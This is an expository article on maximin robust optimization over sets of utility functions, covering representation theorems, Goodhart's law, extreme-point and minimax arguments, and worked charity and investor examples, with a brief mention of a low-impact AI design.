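# Robust optimization over sets of values: why the edge of the set decides the outcome

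## What does it mean to choose against a set of value functions?

Robust optimization is the search for an option that does acceptably well under every assumption on a list, when nobody can say which assumption is true. The uncertain assumption is usually about a fact, such as next year's rainfall or the strength of a batch of steel, but it can also be about the goal. A decision maker may have several candidate measures of how good an outcome is and no way to tell which one is right. One response is to keep all the candidates, find each option's lowest score among them, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. This rule is called maximin (economists often write maxmin), and its results depend heavily on the shape of the set of candidates.

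### From one utility function to a set

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since most choices only determine the chances of various outcomes, decision theorists work with lotteries, which list the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a function gives 10 to a full recovery, 4 to a partial one and 0 to none. A treatment with a 50 per cent chance of full recovery, a 25 per cent chance of partial recovery and a 25 per cent chance of none has an expected utility of 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. From here on, u(x) means the expected utility of option x under the function u.

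The standard theory, founded by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assigns each agent a single value function. Its distinctive premise is the independence axiom, which requires that someone who likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q still does after the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. Anyone who satisfies this axiom, ranks all lotteries consistently and has no sudden jumps in preference acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single function. The person's choices determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Normalization means fixing these two, and it matters when a rule compares the scores of several functions.

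Many people don't have a single, definite utility function. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe someone who thinks an even chance of nothing or $10,000 could be worth any sure amount from $3,500 to $4,500. She has no settled preference between the gamble and a sure $4,000. Economists represent such incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and count her as confident that one option is at least as good as another only when every function in the set agrees. When the functions disagree, this rule doesn't rank the options, so she needs some way to complete the ranking. A cautious way is to value each option at the lowest sure amount that any function in the set treats as its equivalent, which means she would pay at most $3,500 for the gamble.

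In other cases, a person has definite preferences but nobody has measured them. An observer who has seen a few of the person's choices can rule out the utility functions that conflict with them, but a range of functions remains. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that, in their model, the set that remains after a finite number of observations contains the right functions but is too large, and it shrinks as the observer sees more choices.

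A set of value functions can also represent disagreement among people. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that utility functions cause problems when an agent must pursue several independent objectives at once and cannot reduce them to each other. Keeping a separate function for each person or objective avoids this reduction, at least until the agent has to choose.

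These situations lead to the same mathematics but mean different things. If measurements are missing, one function is correct and more data would rule out the others. But when people disagree, every function may be somebody's honest view, and no amount of data will show which to discard. Asking whether a set contains "the true utility function" makes sense only in the first case, or where people believe their disagreement has a right answer.

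Three trustees of a charity disagree about its purpose. One trustee's value function counts only health, another's only schooling, and the third's only forests. We can place these three functions at the corners of a triangle. Every other point of the triangle is then a mixture, meaning a weighted average of the corners with weights that add up to one. The midpoint of one side, for example, gives half weight to health and half to schooling. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so the triangle is convex but the set of three corners is not. The convex hull of a set is the set together with all such mixtures, so the hull of the three corners is the whole triangle. An extreme point is a member of a set that is not a mixture of two other members, so the triangle's only extreme points are its corners. The boundary is the outer edge of a set, which for the triangle is its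 three sides, including the corners. The midpoint of a side is therefore on the boundary but is not extreme, whereas in a disc every boundary point is extreme.

The value set U is the set of utility functions that the agent treats as possibly correct. Unless stated otherwise, U is convex and also closed, meaning that it contains its edge.

### The maximin rule

Let X be the option set: everything the agent can bring about, lotteries included. For each option x in X, define

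V(x) = the minimum of u(x) over all u in U.

The agent then chooses the x that maximizes V(x). This maximum, V*, is called the guaranteed value because the chosen option scores at least V* under every member of the value set. The binding members are those under which it scores exactly V*.

One proposal in AI safety uses the rule to design a low-impact AI, a system that may do something useful but makes nothing worse by any standard its designers think might be right. The designers list the utility functions that could be correct, set each to zero at the status quo, and have the system maximize the lowest expected score. Shutting down at once then scores zero on every function, so the system has reason to follow another plan only if that plan doesn't score below zero on any of them.

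The proposal comes with a small example that has two candidate functions and three options. A coin flip between the first two options is a useful fourth row.

| Option | Score under u1 | Score under u2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip between x1 and x2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The rule picks x3, which neither function ranks first. No lottery over the three options does better. The two scores of x3 add up to 6 and those of x1 or x2 to only 5, so no lottery has a total above 6. Its lower score is therefore at most 3, which x3 already gets under each function. If x3 had scored 2 under each function, a coin flip between x1 and x2 would have won.

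Suppose that, in the same example, the system sees a signal before it acts, and that the signal points to the correct function three times out of four. The plan of following the signal has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function, which beats the compromise. The designers don't have to say how probable u1 or u2 is, which is much of the rule's attraction, but they do need to know how reliable the signal is under each function.

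### Which preferences fit the rule?

An economist can also start from a person's preferences over lotteries and ask what conditions they must meet for the person to act as if by maximin over some set. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, found necessary and sufficient conditions. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, restates them in a convenient form.

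The person's ranking of lotteries must meet several conditions, some of them routine. The person can compare any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle. The ranking is also continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities does not overturn a strict preference. There is a best outcome, which the person likes at least as much as any lottery. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of that best outcome does not change their order. The last requirement is the mixing condition, under which a person who is indifferent between lotteries p and q finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Anyone who meets all of these conditions acts as if they hold a closed, convex set of utility functions and rank each lottery by its lowest expected utility in the set.

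The condition about dilution is the independence axiom restricted to mixtures with the best outcome. It holds because all the functions in Maccheroni's set give that outcome the same score, say 1. Mixing in a 20 per cent chance of it turns every score s into 0.8s + 0.2, so the lowest score stays the lowest and the order of two lotteries does not change. If the functions disagree about the outcome being mixed in, a different function may give the lowest score, and the order may change.

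The mixing condition distinguishes this person from an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. Maccheroni's condition allows a coin flip between two equally good lotteries to be better than either one, whereas full independence requires it to be exactly as good. In the table, x1 and x2 each have a lowest score of 0, and the coin flip between them has a lowest score of 2.5. No single utility function can produce that pattern, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. A maximin agent is also never averse to hedging. If p and q both have a lowest score of k, every function in the set gives each of them at least k, and therefore gives any mixture of them at least k.

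Cerreia-Vioglio showed that the pessimism comes from the taste for hedging and requires neither condition about the best outcome. A person whose choices satisfy consistent ranking, a form of continuity and the mixing condition still acts as if taking the worst of many evaluations. Each evaluation is then a rescaled expected utility, and the rescaling may differ from one function to the next. Adding the conditions about the best outcome only makes the evaluations plain expected utilities.

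Flipping a coin can be cautious, in Cerreia-Vioglio's account, because a person who is unsure what x and y are worth already expects to end up with the worse of the two, whichever she picks. The coin brings chance into the choice, but it exposes her to nothing worse than she already expected and gives her a chance at the better outcome. It is less clear how many people feel this way. Cerreia-Vioglio cites a review by Camerer and Ho of about twenty experiments. Almost all of them found that people are not indifferent to mixing, but in only half did most departures from indifference fit a preference for mixing.

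Gilboa and Schmeidler's better-known 1989 theorem has the same form, but the doubt is about probabilities rather than utilities. The person has a single utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions over states of the world, and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across those distributions. Here too, a taste for hedging, called uncertainty aversion, replaces the independence axiom.

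Neither theorem specifies which set to use. Maccheroni starts from preferences and derives a set that fits them. The designer of an AI system instead starts with a set and lets the rule generate the behaviour, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the designer's set is any good. The set may be misspecified, by leaving out the true utility function or by including functions that nobody has reason to believe.

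### Goodhart's law

Experience with single measures suggests what can go wrong. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to guide policy. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, is usually applied to a proxy, a measurable objective that someone optimizes in place of the true one.

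Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the law, building on Garrabrant's December 2017 list. In their basic model, a goal G and a proxy M each give a number to every state of the world, and a regulator admits only the states in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. In regressional Goodhart, M is G plus random noise, so the states that pass tend to be ones where the noise raised M, and G tends to be lower than M suggests. This effect is unavoidable but fairly mild, because harder selection still improves G on average. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and in adversarial Goodhart, other agents with aims of their own break it.

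Extremal Goodhart is the mechanism that matters most for value sets. It occurs when selection on the proxy pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first case, the proxy is a simplification that was good enough over the observed range. Suppose the true goal is G = x − x²/100, and someone who has only seen values of x between 0 and 5 adopts the proxy M = x. The error never exceeds 0.25 within that range, but the goal peaks at 25 when x is 50 and falls back to zero when the proxy reaches 100. In the second case, the proxy is exactly right where people learned it, but the world works differently elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.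 A rule learned near the ground will mislead anyone who uses it to choose a very high site.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and warns that behaviour can change with little or no notice. A proxy that has passed every test under moderate optimization may still fail under strong optimization, but it does not have to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, which is roughly how often very large gaps occur. Depending on that tail, over-optimizing the measure may be useless for the goal or may harm it, and Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long.

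With a single proxy, the optimizer gains from any outcome that the proxy overrates. Under maximin, an outcome that one function overrates gets a high score only if all the other functions also score it highly. If the true utility function belongs to the set, the chosen option is worth at least V* by that function, however strong the optimization. But V(x) is still a single number for each option, computed from a set that somebody drew up on limited evidence, and the optimizer maximizes that number. Replacing one proxy with a set may therefore move the failure rather than remove it.

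## Why does the worst-case utility function lie at the edge of the set?

To score an option by maximin, an agent holds the option fixed and finds the utility function in the value set that gives that option the lowest expected utility. Some extreme point of the set always gives the lowest score, because every other member's score is a weighted average of extreme points' scores, and an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. The agent therefore needs to check only the extreme points.

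### The argument for a triangle

Suppose the charity's three trustees consider a grant that scores 6 on the health function, 3 on the schooling function and 1 on the forests function. A mixture with half its weight on health and a quarter on each of the others gives the grant 3 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 4. Scores mix in this way because expected utility is a weighted sum. If option x leads to outcomes o1, ..., on with probabilities p1, ..., pn, then

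u(x) = p1·u(o1) + ... + pn·u(on).

The option x fixes the probabilities, so its score u(x) is linear in u, which means that mixing two utility functions mixes their scores in the same proportions. For a polygon with corners u1, ..., uk, this linearity gives a three-line proof.

1. Every member u is a mixture w1·u1 + ... + wk·uk of the corners.
2. By linearity, u(x) = w1·u1(x) + ... + wk·uk(x), which is at least as high as the lowest corner score.
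3. The corner with the lowest score is itself a member, so the minimum over the polygon equals the minimum over its corners.

You can also see this on the triangle. The members that give the grant the same score form a straight line across it, and the lines for different scores are parallel. If you slide a ruler across the triangle towards lower scores, keeping it parallel to these lines, the last thing it touches is either a corner or a whole side. It touches a side when two corners tie for the lowest score, and then every mixture of those two corners is a worst member too.

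An interior member of the triangle can give the lowest score only if all three corners tie, in which case every member gives that score. Suppose instead that an interior member u gave the lowest score and some member v gave a higher one. Because u is in the interior, the line from v to u can be extended slightly past u without leaving the triangle. The score is linear and falls from v to u, so it keeps falling beyond u. Some member therefore scores the option lower than u does, which contradicts the assumption. Complete ties do occur. Option x3 in the earlier table scored 3 under both functions and therefore under all their mixtures, and maximizing the lowest score often leads to such options.

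### Sets that are not polygons

A disc has infinitely many extreme points, and a set of utility functions for money may have infinitely many dimensions, so the first line of the proof needs a replacement. Mark Krein and David Milman supplied one in 1940 by proving that a compact convex set is the smallest closed convex set that contains its extreme points. The theorem holds in locally convex spaces, which include all the usual spaces of functions. In finitely many dimensions, compact means closed and bounded. A set without its edge may have no lowest score, only scores that approach a limit, and in an unbounded set the scores may fall without bound.

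Heinz Bauer's maximum principle of 1958 applies to the search for the worst-case utility function. Mathematicians usually state it for the maximum of a convex function. *NP/CLP Equivalence* (2015) gives the version needed here, with the signs reversed, in which a continuous concave function on a compact convex set reaches its minimum at some extreme point. A function is concave if its value at a mixture is at least the mixture of its values, so linear functions qualify. The principle doesn't require full continuity. In the version given in *Remarks on the Γ-regularization of Non-convex and Non-semi-continuous Functions* (2016), again with the signs reversed, the value at a point may jump below the values nearby, but not above them.

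The same reasoning applies to a cautious person who prices a gamble using her most pessimistic utility function. If two functions both value the gamble at $3,500 or more, each gives it at least the utility of a sure $3,500. Any mixture of the two does too, so a mixture never values the gamble lower than both of the original functions do.

The result applies to mixtures of utility functions, not to mixtures of the parameters that describe them. Suppose a landfill will open somewhere along a ten-mile road, and a family scores a house by the square of its distance from the landfill. A house at mile 5 scores 25 if the landfill is at either end of the road and 0 if it is at mile 5, so the worst location for the landfill is the middle of the road. Any mixture of the functions for the two ends gives the house 25, so the function for a landfill at mile 5 is not such a mixture. It is an extreme point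 in the space of utility functions. A designer who describes the candidates by a parameter, such as a degree of risk aversion, therefore can't assume that checking the two ends of its range is enough.

### What the rule ignores

Suppose consultants propose a thousand more value functions, each a compromise between the three trustees' functions. All of them lie in the triangle, so adding or removing them doesn't change any option's lowest score, and the charity's choice stays the same.

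For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a designer who lists three functions also admits their mixtures. In *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) use this fact to treat every set of uncertain parameters as convex in linear problems, but not in nonlinear ones, where the landfill difficulty can arise. They also describe how to solve robust problems using only a few members of the set. The analyst solves the problem for a short list of candidates, searches the full set for one for which the solution fails, adds it to the list and repeats the process. This often reaches the best solution after a few rounds.

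Adding a single function outside the hull can greatly change an option's worst-case score. If nine functions give an option scores from 6 to 8, with an average of 7, adding a tenth that scores it 0 lowers the minimum from 6 to 0 but the average only to 6.3. The new function lowers the minimum only for options that it scores below all the existing members. A function that scores every option higher than the others do leaves every minimum unchanged, however different it is from them.

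The number of people who hold a function has no effect on the maximin result. If 999 donors hold the health function and one holds the forests function, maximin gives the same result as it would with the numbers reversed. In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018) accept this for group decisions, using the least favourable utility of any member for the whole group.

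Decision theorists have treated insensitivity to duplicates as a virtue. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for choice under uncertainty through axioms, and a list of such axioms in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) includes "column duplication". This axiom applies to a table with a row for each option and a column for each possible state of the world, and it requires that adding a copy of an existing column not change the recommended option. The axiom is sensible when the columns are states without probabilities, because an analyst can split "rain" into "rain before noon" and "rain after noon" without learning anything. It is much less appealing when each column is a person, because a duplicate column then represents another person who holds the same values.

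In *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, Wu and Xu (2022) start from a nominal utility function, which is the decision maker's best guess, and admit all functions within a certain distance of it that meet their other requirements. The best guess determines where the set lies. But if the other requirements leave room around it in every direction, it can be a worst-case function only when all functions in the set are equally bad.

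### Sets built from answers about lotteries

Preference robust optimization applies maximin to a person's attitude to risk. Its standard model comes from *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015). Analysts had usually asked a person some questions, fitted one utility curve to the answers and optimized that. According to *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021), Armbruster and Delage objected that answers rarely determine a single curve and that relying on one estimate is risky when others nearby are just as plausible. They instead keep every utility function that fits the answers and has some general property, such as risk aversion. They illustrate the method with a portfolio problem.

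Suppose an investor may end up with anything from $0 to $100. The set contains every utility function u with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 that never falls and is concave, so that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. For a single quantity such as money, concavity means risk aversion. An interviewer offers her a choice between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and she takes the $30. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so her choice means that u($30) ≥ 0.5.

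Any answer of this kind is a linear inequality in u. If two functions satisfy it, so do their mixtures. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore concludes that the set of functions that fit all the answers is convex. Methods now exist for choosing questions that shrink this set quickly.

To find the worst function, the analyst only has to consider chains of straight lines that bend at amounts the interviewer mentioned. For any function that fits the answer, the analyst can keep its values at the amounts in the question ($0, $30 and $100) and join these points with straight lines. The new function still fits the answer and is still concave. It never lies above the old one, because a concave curve never lies below the straight line between two of its points. The unknowns are the heights of the chain at those amounts, and both the score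 and the requirements are linear in them. The search is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Armbruster and Delage showed that, under mild conditions, the whole maximin problem also reduces to a linear program.

In the example, the worst chain has heights 0, 0.5 and 1. Each dollar up to $30 adds 1/60 to the investor's utility, and each dollar after that adds only 1/140. A sure $35 scores about 0.536, and an even chance of $20 or $60 scores about 0.524, so the method ranks the sure amount higher. Before she answered, the worst function was a straight line from 0 to 1, which gave the sure amount 0.35 and the gamble 0.40.

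### Why there are so few kinks

The extreme-point argument also limits how complicated a worst-case function has to be. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) recall a 1916 result by Blaschke and Pick that the building blocks of convex functions of one variable are functions that take the larger of two straight lines. The building blocks of concave functions are the same functions turned upside down, so they take the smaller of two lines and have at most one kink. In the investor's case, each rises steadily to 1 at some target amount and is flat from there on. An investor with a target of $30 gains nothing from having more than $30. Before the investor answers any questions, every continuous function in her set is a mixture of such target functions.

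An answer cuts a piece off the set and creates new extreme points along the cut. Lester Dubins proved that after n cuts, each extreme point is a mixture of at most n + 1 of the original ones. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) illustrates this with a cube. When a plane slices off one corner, the cut face is a triangle whose corners lie on edges of the cube, so each is a mixture of two of the cube's corners. After n answers, each extreme utility function therefore combines at most n + 1 targets and has at most n + 1 kinks. In the utility example, the worst function after one answer puts a weight of 2/7 on a target of $30 and 5/7 on a target of $100.

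Probability theory has the same bound in another form. The weights on the targets are a probability distribution, and every answer restricts an average over it. *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (2026) reports that the extreme distributions under d such restrictions put all their weight on at most d + 1 points.

### A function that may describe nobody

The investor's worst-case function bends at $30 because the interviewer asked about $30. If the interviewer had offered her $40 and she had accepted, the function would have bent at $40. The function also implies that she is exactly indifferent between the $30 and the gamble, although she may have found the choice easy. It implies that she is neutral towards risk between $30 and $100, but only because nobody asked her about that range. Someone who owes a friend $30 might have values like these, but most people probably don't,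 and the method doesn't require evidence that anyone does. The function gives useful lower limits, but it isn't necessarily a good description of her.

Defining the set differently changes the worst-case function's odd features but doesn't remove them. Augias and Uhe studied sets of convex functions that lie between an upper and a lower curve and have limited slopes. They found that an extreme function follows one of the two curves except on certain intervals, where it is straight. The same result holds for concave utilities, which are convex functions turned upside down. An analyst who draws a band around a plausible utility curve therefore gets worst-case functions that run partly along the edges of the band.

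When utility depends on more than one attribute, such as health and income, extreme functions need not look odd. Augias and Uhe cite proofs by Johansen and Bronshtein that the extreme functions are dense among convex functions of two or more variables, meaning that every convex function has extreme ones arbitrarily close to it. Reversing the signs gives the same result for concave functions. An extreme utility function can therefore be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so its shape alone is no reason to reject it.

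## Where does the chosen outcome end up?

The search for a worst-case function holds one option fixed. To choose between options, the agent maximizes V(x), the utility of option x under its worst-case function. Different options may have different worst-case functions, so V can combine parts of several utility functions. The shape of V limits where the best option can lie.

Suppose the charity drops forests and divides a budget of 10 between health work, which costs 1 per unit, and schooling, which costs 2 per unit. If it spends the whole budget on a units of health work and b units of schooling, then a + 2b = 10, where a and b are at least 0. The trustees now agree that a plan is worth wa + (1 − w)b and disagree only about the weight w. Their value set contains every such function with w between a lower limit L and 0.9. At first, let L be 0.30.

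### The shape of V

On the budget line a = 10 − 2b, so the function with weight w gives a plan the score 10w + (1 − 3w)b. The value set has two extreme points, w = 0.30 and w = 0.9, and V is the lower of their two scores. Under w = 0.30 the score is 3 + 0.1b, which rises slowly as the charity buys more schooling. Under w = 0.9 it is 9 − 1.7b, which falls steeply. V therefore rises from 3 to 3.33 along the first line until the two lines cross at b = 3.33, then falls to 0.5 along the second. The maximin plan is at the crossing, with 3.33 units of each good and a guaranteed value of 3.33.

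V is concave for every value set, for the same reason that a maximin agent is never averse to hedging. If z is a mixture with weight t on option x and 1 − t on option y, the value of z under every member of U is at least t·V(x) + (1 − t)·V(y), so V(z) is too. Every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, so an agent that can't raise V by any small change has already found the best option.

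If the value set has finitely many extreme points, V consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. On each piece one extreme member gives the lowest score, and at a kink two or more members tie for the lowest. By a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967, V changes in any direction from a kink at the lowest of the tied members' rates. The charity's plan is at a kink, where buying more schooling lowers V by 1.7 per unit and buying less lowers it by 0.1 per unit. With a single linear score, a plan partway along the budget line could be best only if every plan on the line scored the same.

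### The minimax theorem

Instead of starting from an option and finding its worst function, one can start from a function, find the best option under it, and look for the function whose best option scores lowest. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, compares the two orders to a game in which one player picks x to raise the score and the other picks u to lower it. Whoever moves second sees the other's move and has the advantage, so

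max over x of (min over u of u(x)) ≤ min over u of (max over x of u(x)).

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the max-min and min-max values are equal. Von Neumann proved the first one in 1928, for two players who each choose probabilities over a finite list, with a score that is linear in each player's choice. His theorem covers an agent that picks a lottery over finitely many options against an opponent that picks a mixture of finitely many utility functions. In *Utility-Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson call the player who picks the lottery Dr. Jekyll and the player who picks the utility function Mr. Hyde.

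Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) contains the version most people now use. It requires both sets to be convex and at least one to be compact. For any number c, the options that score at least c under a given function must form a convex set, and so must the functions that score a given option at most c. The score may jump only in certain directions. Expected utility is linear in the option and in the function, so those sets are automatically convex. In *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* (2002), Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán trace the linear case with one compact set to a two-page note by Kneser in 1952. They show that Kneser's theorem and several later ones follow from von Neumann's by elementary steps.

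Convexity of the option set is the condition most likely to fail in practice. In Calder's counterexample, the maximizer can choose only −1 or 1, the minimizer can choose any number between them, and the score is the product. A maximizer who moves first gets −1, and one who moves second gets at least 0. Allowing lotteries closes this gap, because an even chance of −1 and 1 has an expected score of 0 whatever the minimizer does. The coin flip between x1 and x2 in the earlier table raised the guaranteed value in the same way. Kawase and Sumita (2018) point out in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* that the best lottery can also be easier to compute than the best single option.

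A lottery guarantees only an expected value. After the draw, the agent has either x1 or x2, and that option scores 0 under one of the two functions. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) points out that randomizing naturally suits an agent that will act several times and cares about the total. The mathematics is the same for a single irreversible act, but the expected value is less reassuring there.

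Infinite sets can break the theorem even when both players randomize. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) repeats a textbook example that amounts to a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever moves second is almost certain to win, because for any lottery over whole numbers there is a number that will very probably be larger than the one drawn. Compactness rules this out, so a designer who lists finitely many utility functions and allows lotteries doesn't face this problem.

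### One objective that the set selects

Suppose that U and X are both convex and compact, and that scores are continuous. Let x* be the maximin option, and let u* be the member of U whose best available option scores lowest. Then

V* = min over u of u(x*) ≤ u*(x*) ≤ max over x of u*(x) = V*.

The first inequality holds because u* is one of the members, and the second because x* is one of the options. The final equality follows from the minimax theorem. The chain begins and ends with V*, so every term in it equals V*. The maximin option therefore maximizes u*, the least-favourable utility, and u* is a binding member at that option.

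In the earlier table of three options, x3 scored 3 under both functions but ranked first under neither. It ranks first under an even mixture of the two, where it scores 3 and each of the other options scores 2.5. In the charity's case, the best plan under weight w is to spend everything on one good, which scores the larger of 10w and 5(1 − w). This best score is lowest at w = 1/3, where both numbers are 3.33. So u* has w = 1/3, which is inside the value set. It is a mixture of 17/18 of the function with w = 0.30 and 1/18 of the function with w = 0.9.

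The weights that mix members of U into u* correspond to what statisticians call the least favourable prior, where a prior assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes how statisticians find this prior by solving a game in which Nature chooses it. The method also works for an agent that minimizes its largest regret, where regret is its shortfall from the best it could have done in each state. That best score doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the rule still maximizes expected utility under some prior, though usually a different one.

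According to *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025), when someone chooses among J treatments, some least favourable prior puts all its probability on at most J states. By similar reasoning, an agent choosing among J basic options and their lotteries has a u* that mixes at most J extreme members of the value set. Sometimes nearly all the weight is on one of them.

A maximin agent therefore chooses as an ordinary maximizer would. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) makes this point about followers of Wald, the statistician who brought the worst-case rule into statistics. Their preferences may violate expected utility theory, but they always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. This is compatible with the preference for coin flips in Maccheroni's theorem. If the agent can choose any lottery over x1 and x2, it picks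 the coin flip. All those lotteries have the same expected utility under the even mixture of u1 and u2, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell that the agent strictly preferred the coin flip.

But u* depends on the options as well as on the value set. If schooling becomes as cheap as health work, the budget line is a + b = 10, and the charity buys 5 units of each. That plan is optimal only if w = 1/2, whereas the earlier one required w = 1/3. Someone who watched both choices and assumed a single fixed weight would find the charity inconsistent.

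Finance has a well-known example. Suppose an asset will pay 1 or nothing, and a trader believes only that the chance of payment is between 0.4 and 0.6. At a price of 0.5, buying and short-selling each have a worst expected result of −0.1, so she stays out of the market, as she does at every price between 0.4 and 0.6. A trader with a single probability would buy at any price below it and sell at any price above it. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) credits Dow and da Costa Werlang with showing in 1992 that no expected-utility maximizer stays out over such a wide range. The paper then shows that the difference disappears when traders use limit orders, which set out in advance what to do at each price. The trader then makes one choice from one option set, and her behaviour fits a single probability.

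Knowing u* doesn't always tell an agent what to do. With w = 1/3, every plan on the charity's original budget line scores 3.33. An agent that received this function without the set might spend everything on health work, which guarantees only 3. This problem doesn't arise when u* has a single best option. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) relies on the corresponding fact about priors, which is that a rule that is the only best response to a least favourable prior is the only equilibrium rule.

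### What lies on an edge

The summary "maximin drives the outcome to the extremes" is ambiguous. "Extremes" could refer to the utility functions or to the options, and it could mean a boundary or an extreme point.

As the triangle argument showed, the binding members lie on the boundary of U unless every member gives the chosen option the same score. The charity's plan is an exception because the score is the same for every w when a = b. Every weight from 0.30 to 0.9 is then binding, so u* can lie inside the set. In a partial tie, where the binding members form one side of a triangle, u* may lie partway along that side.

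The chosen option x* lies on the boundary of X whenever u* is not constant on X. If x* were in the interior, the line to x* from an option y with a lower score under u* could continue a little further within X. Because u* is linear, the score would keep rising along that line, so x* would not be the best option under u*. When X contains all lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, a lottery on the boundary gives zero probability to at least one outcome. The chosen lottery gives zero probability to every outcome whose score under u* is below the maximum.

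The charity's plan lies between the two ends of the budget line, which is possible because u* is constant along that line. If the charity may also leave money unspent, X becomes a triangle whose corners are spending nothing, spending everything on health work and spending everything on schooling. u* is then no longer constant, because it assigns 0 to spending nothing. The same plan is still the best, but it now lies on the triangle's sloping side, which is part of the boundary. Whether an outcome counts as on the edge can therefore depend on whether the analyst includes options that nobody would choose.

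The chosen option is only sometimes an extreme point of X. When an agent maximizes a single linear function, at least one extreme point is among the best options. A maximin agent may have to mix options, as the charity does when it puts a third of its budget into health work and two thirds into schooling. Kawase and Sumita note that with n objectives the agent never needs to mix more than n basic options. With one objective, this is the familiar result that mixing is unnecessary.

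In *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann studied decision makers who don't know the correct probabilities. They proved that, for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, one can construct a problem in which a random decision strictly beats every fixed one. The proof doesn't establish how common such problems are. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives an example in which a decision maker combines two signals without knowing how they are correlated, and then takes one of three actions. The best value she can guarantee is 1.55. After one particular pair of signals, she has to randomize to guarantee that much, because always taking the first action can lower the value to 1.35, always taking the second can lower it to 1.5, and always taking the third also falls short of 1.55.

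In other problems a single option hedges without a lottery. Option x3 in the table is an extreme point, because no lottery over the other two gives the same scores. In some problems no hedge is needed. Abbas and Matheson compare three investment funds under three utility functions that differ in risk aversion, each scaled from 0 to 1. One fund has better prospects than the others at every level of return, so it ranks first under every function. Every fund gets its lowest score under the least risk-averse function. Both orders of play therefore lead to that fund and that function, with an expected utility of 0.64.

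### Why the outcome jumps

Suppose the trustees now rule out weights below 0.34, so L rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The table shows four plans on the original budget line, with their scores under several weights and their lowest scores before and after the change.

| Health work (a) | Schooling (b) | w = 0.30 | w = 1/3 | w = 0.34 | w = 0.9 | V with L = 0.30 | V with L = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
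| 10 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 3.20 | 3.36 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The charity now spends its whole budget on health work. Its guaranteed value rises from 3.33 to 3.40, and schooling falls from 3.33 units to none. The value set no longer contains w = 1/3, so u* is the nearest remaining member, w = 0.34. It is the only binding member and an extreme point of U. It isn't constant on the budget line, and the plan that maximizes it is an extreme point of X.

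The jump comes from the left-hand piece of V, where schooling (b) is below 3.33 units and V = 10L + (1 − 3L)b. The slope of this piece is 0.1 when L is 0.30, zero when L is 1/3 and −0.02 when L is 0.34. At L = 1/3, every plan from all health work to equal amounts of the two goods guarantees 3.33. If L is slightly lower, equal amounts is the unique best plan, and if L is slightly higher, all health work is. The maximum guarantee, V*, changes gradually, since it is 3.33 for every L up to 1/3 and 10L after that.

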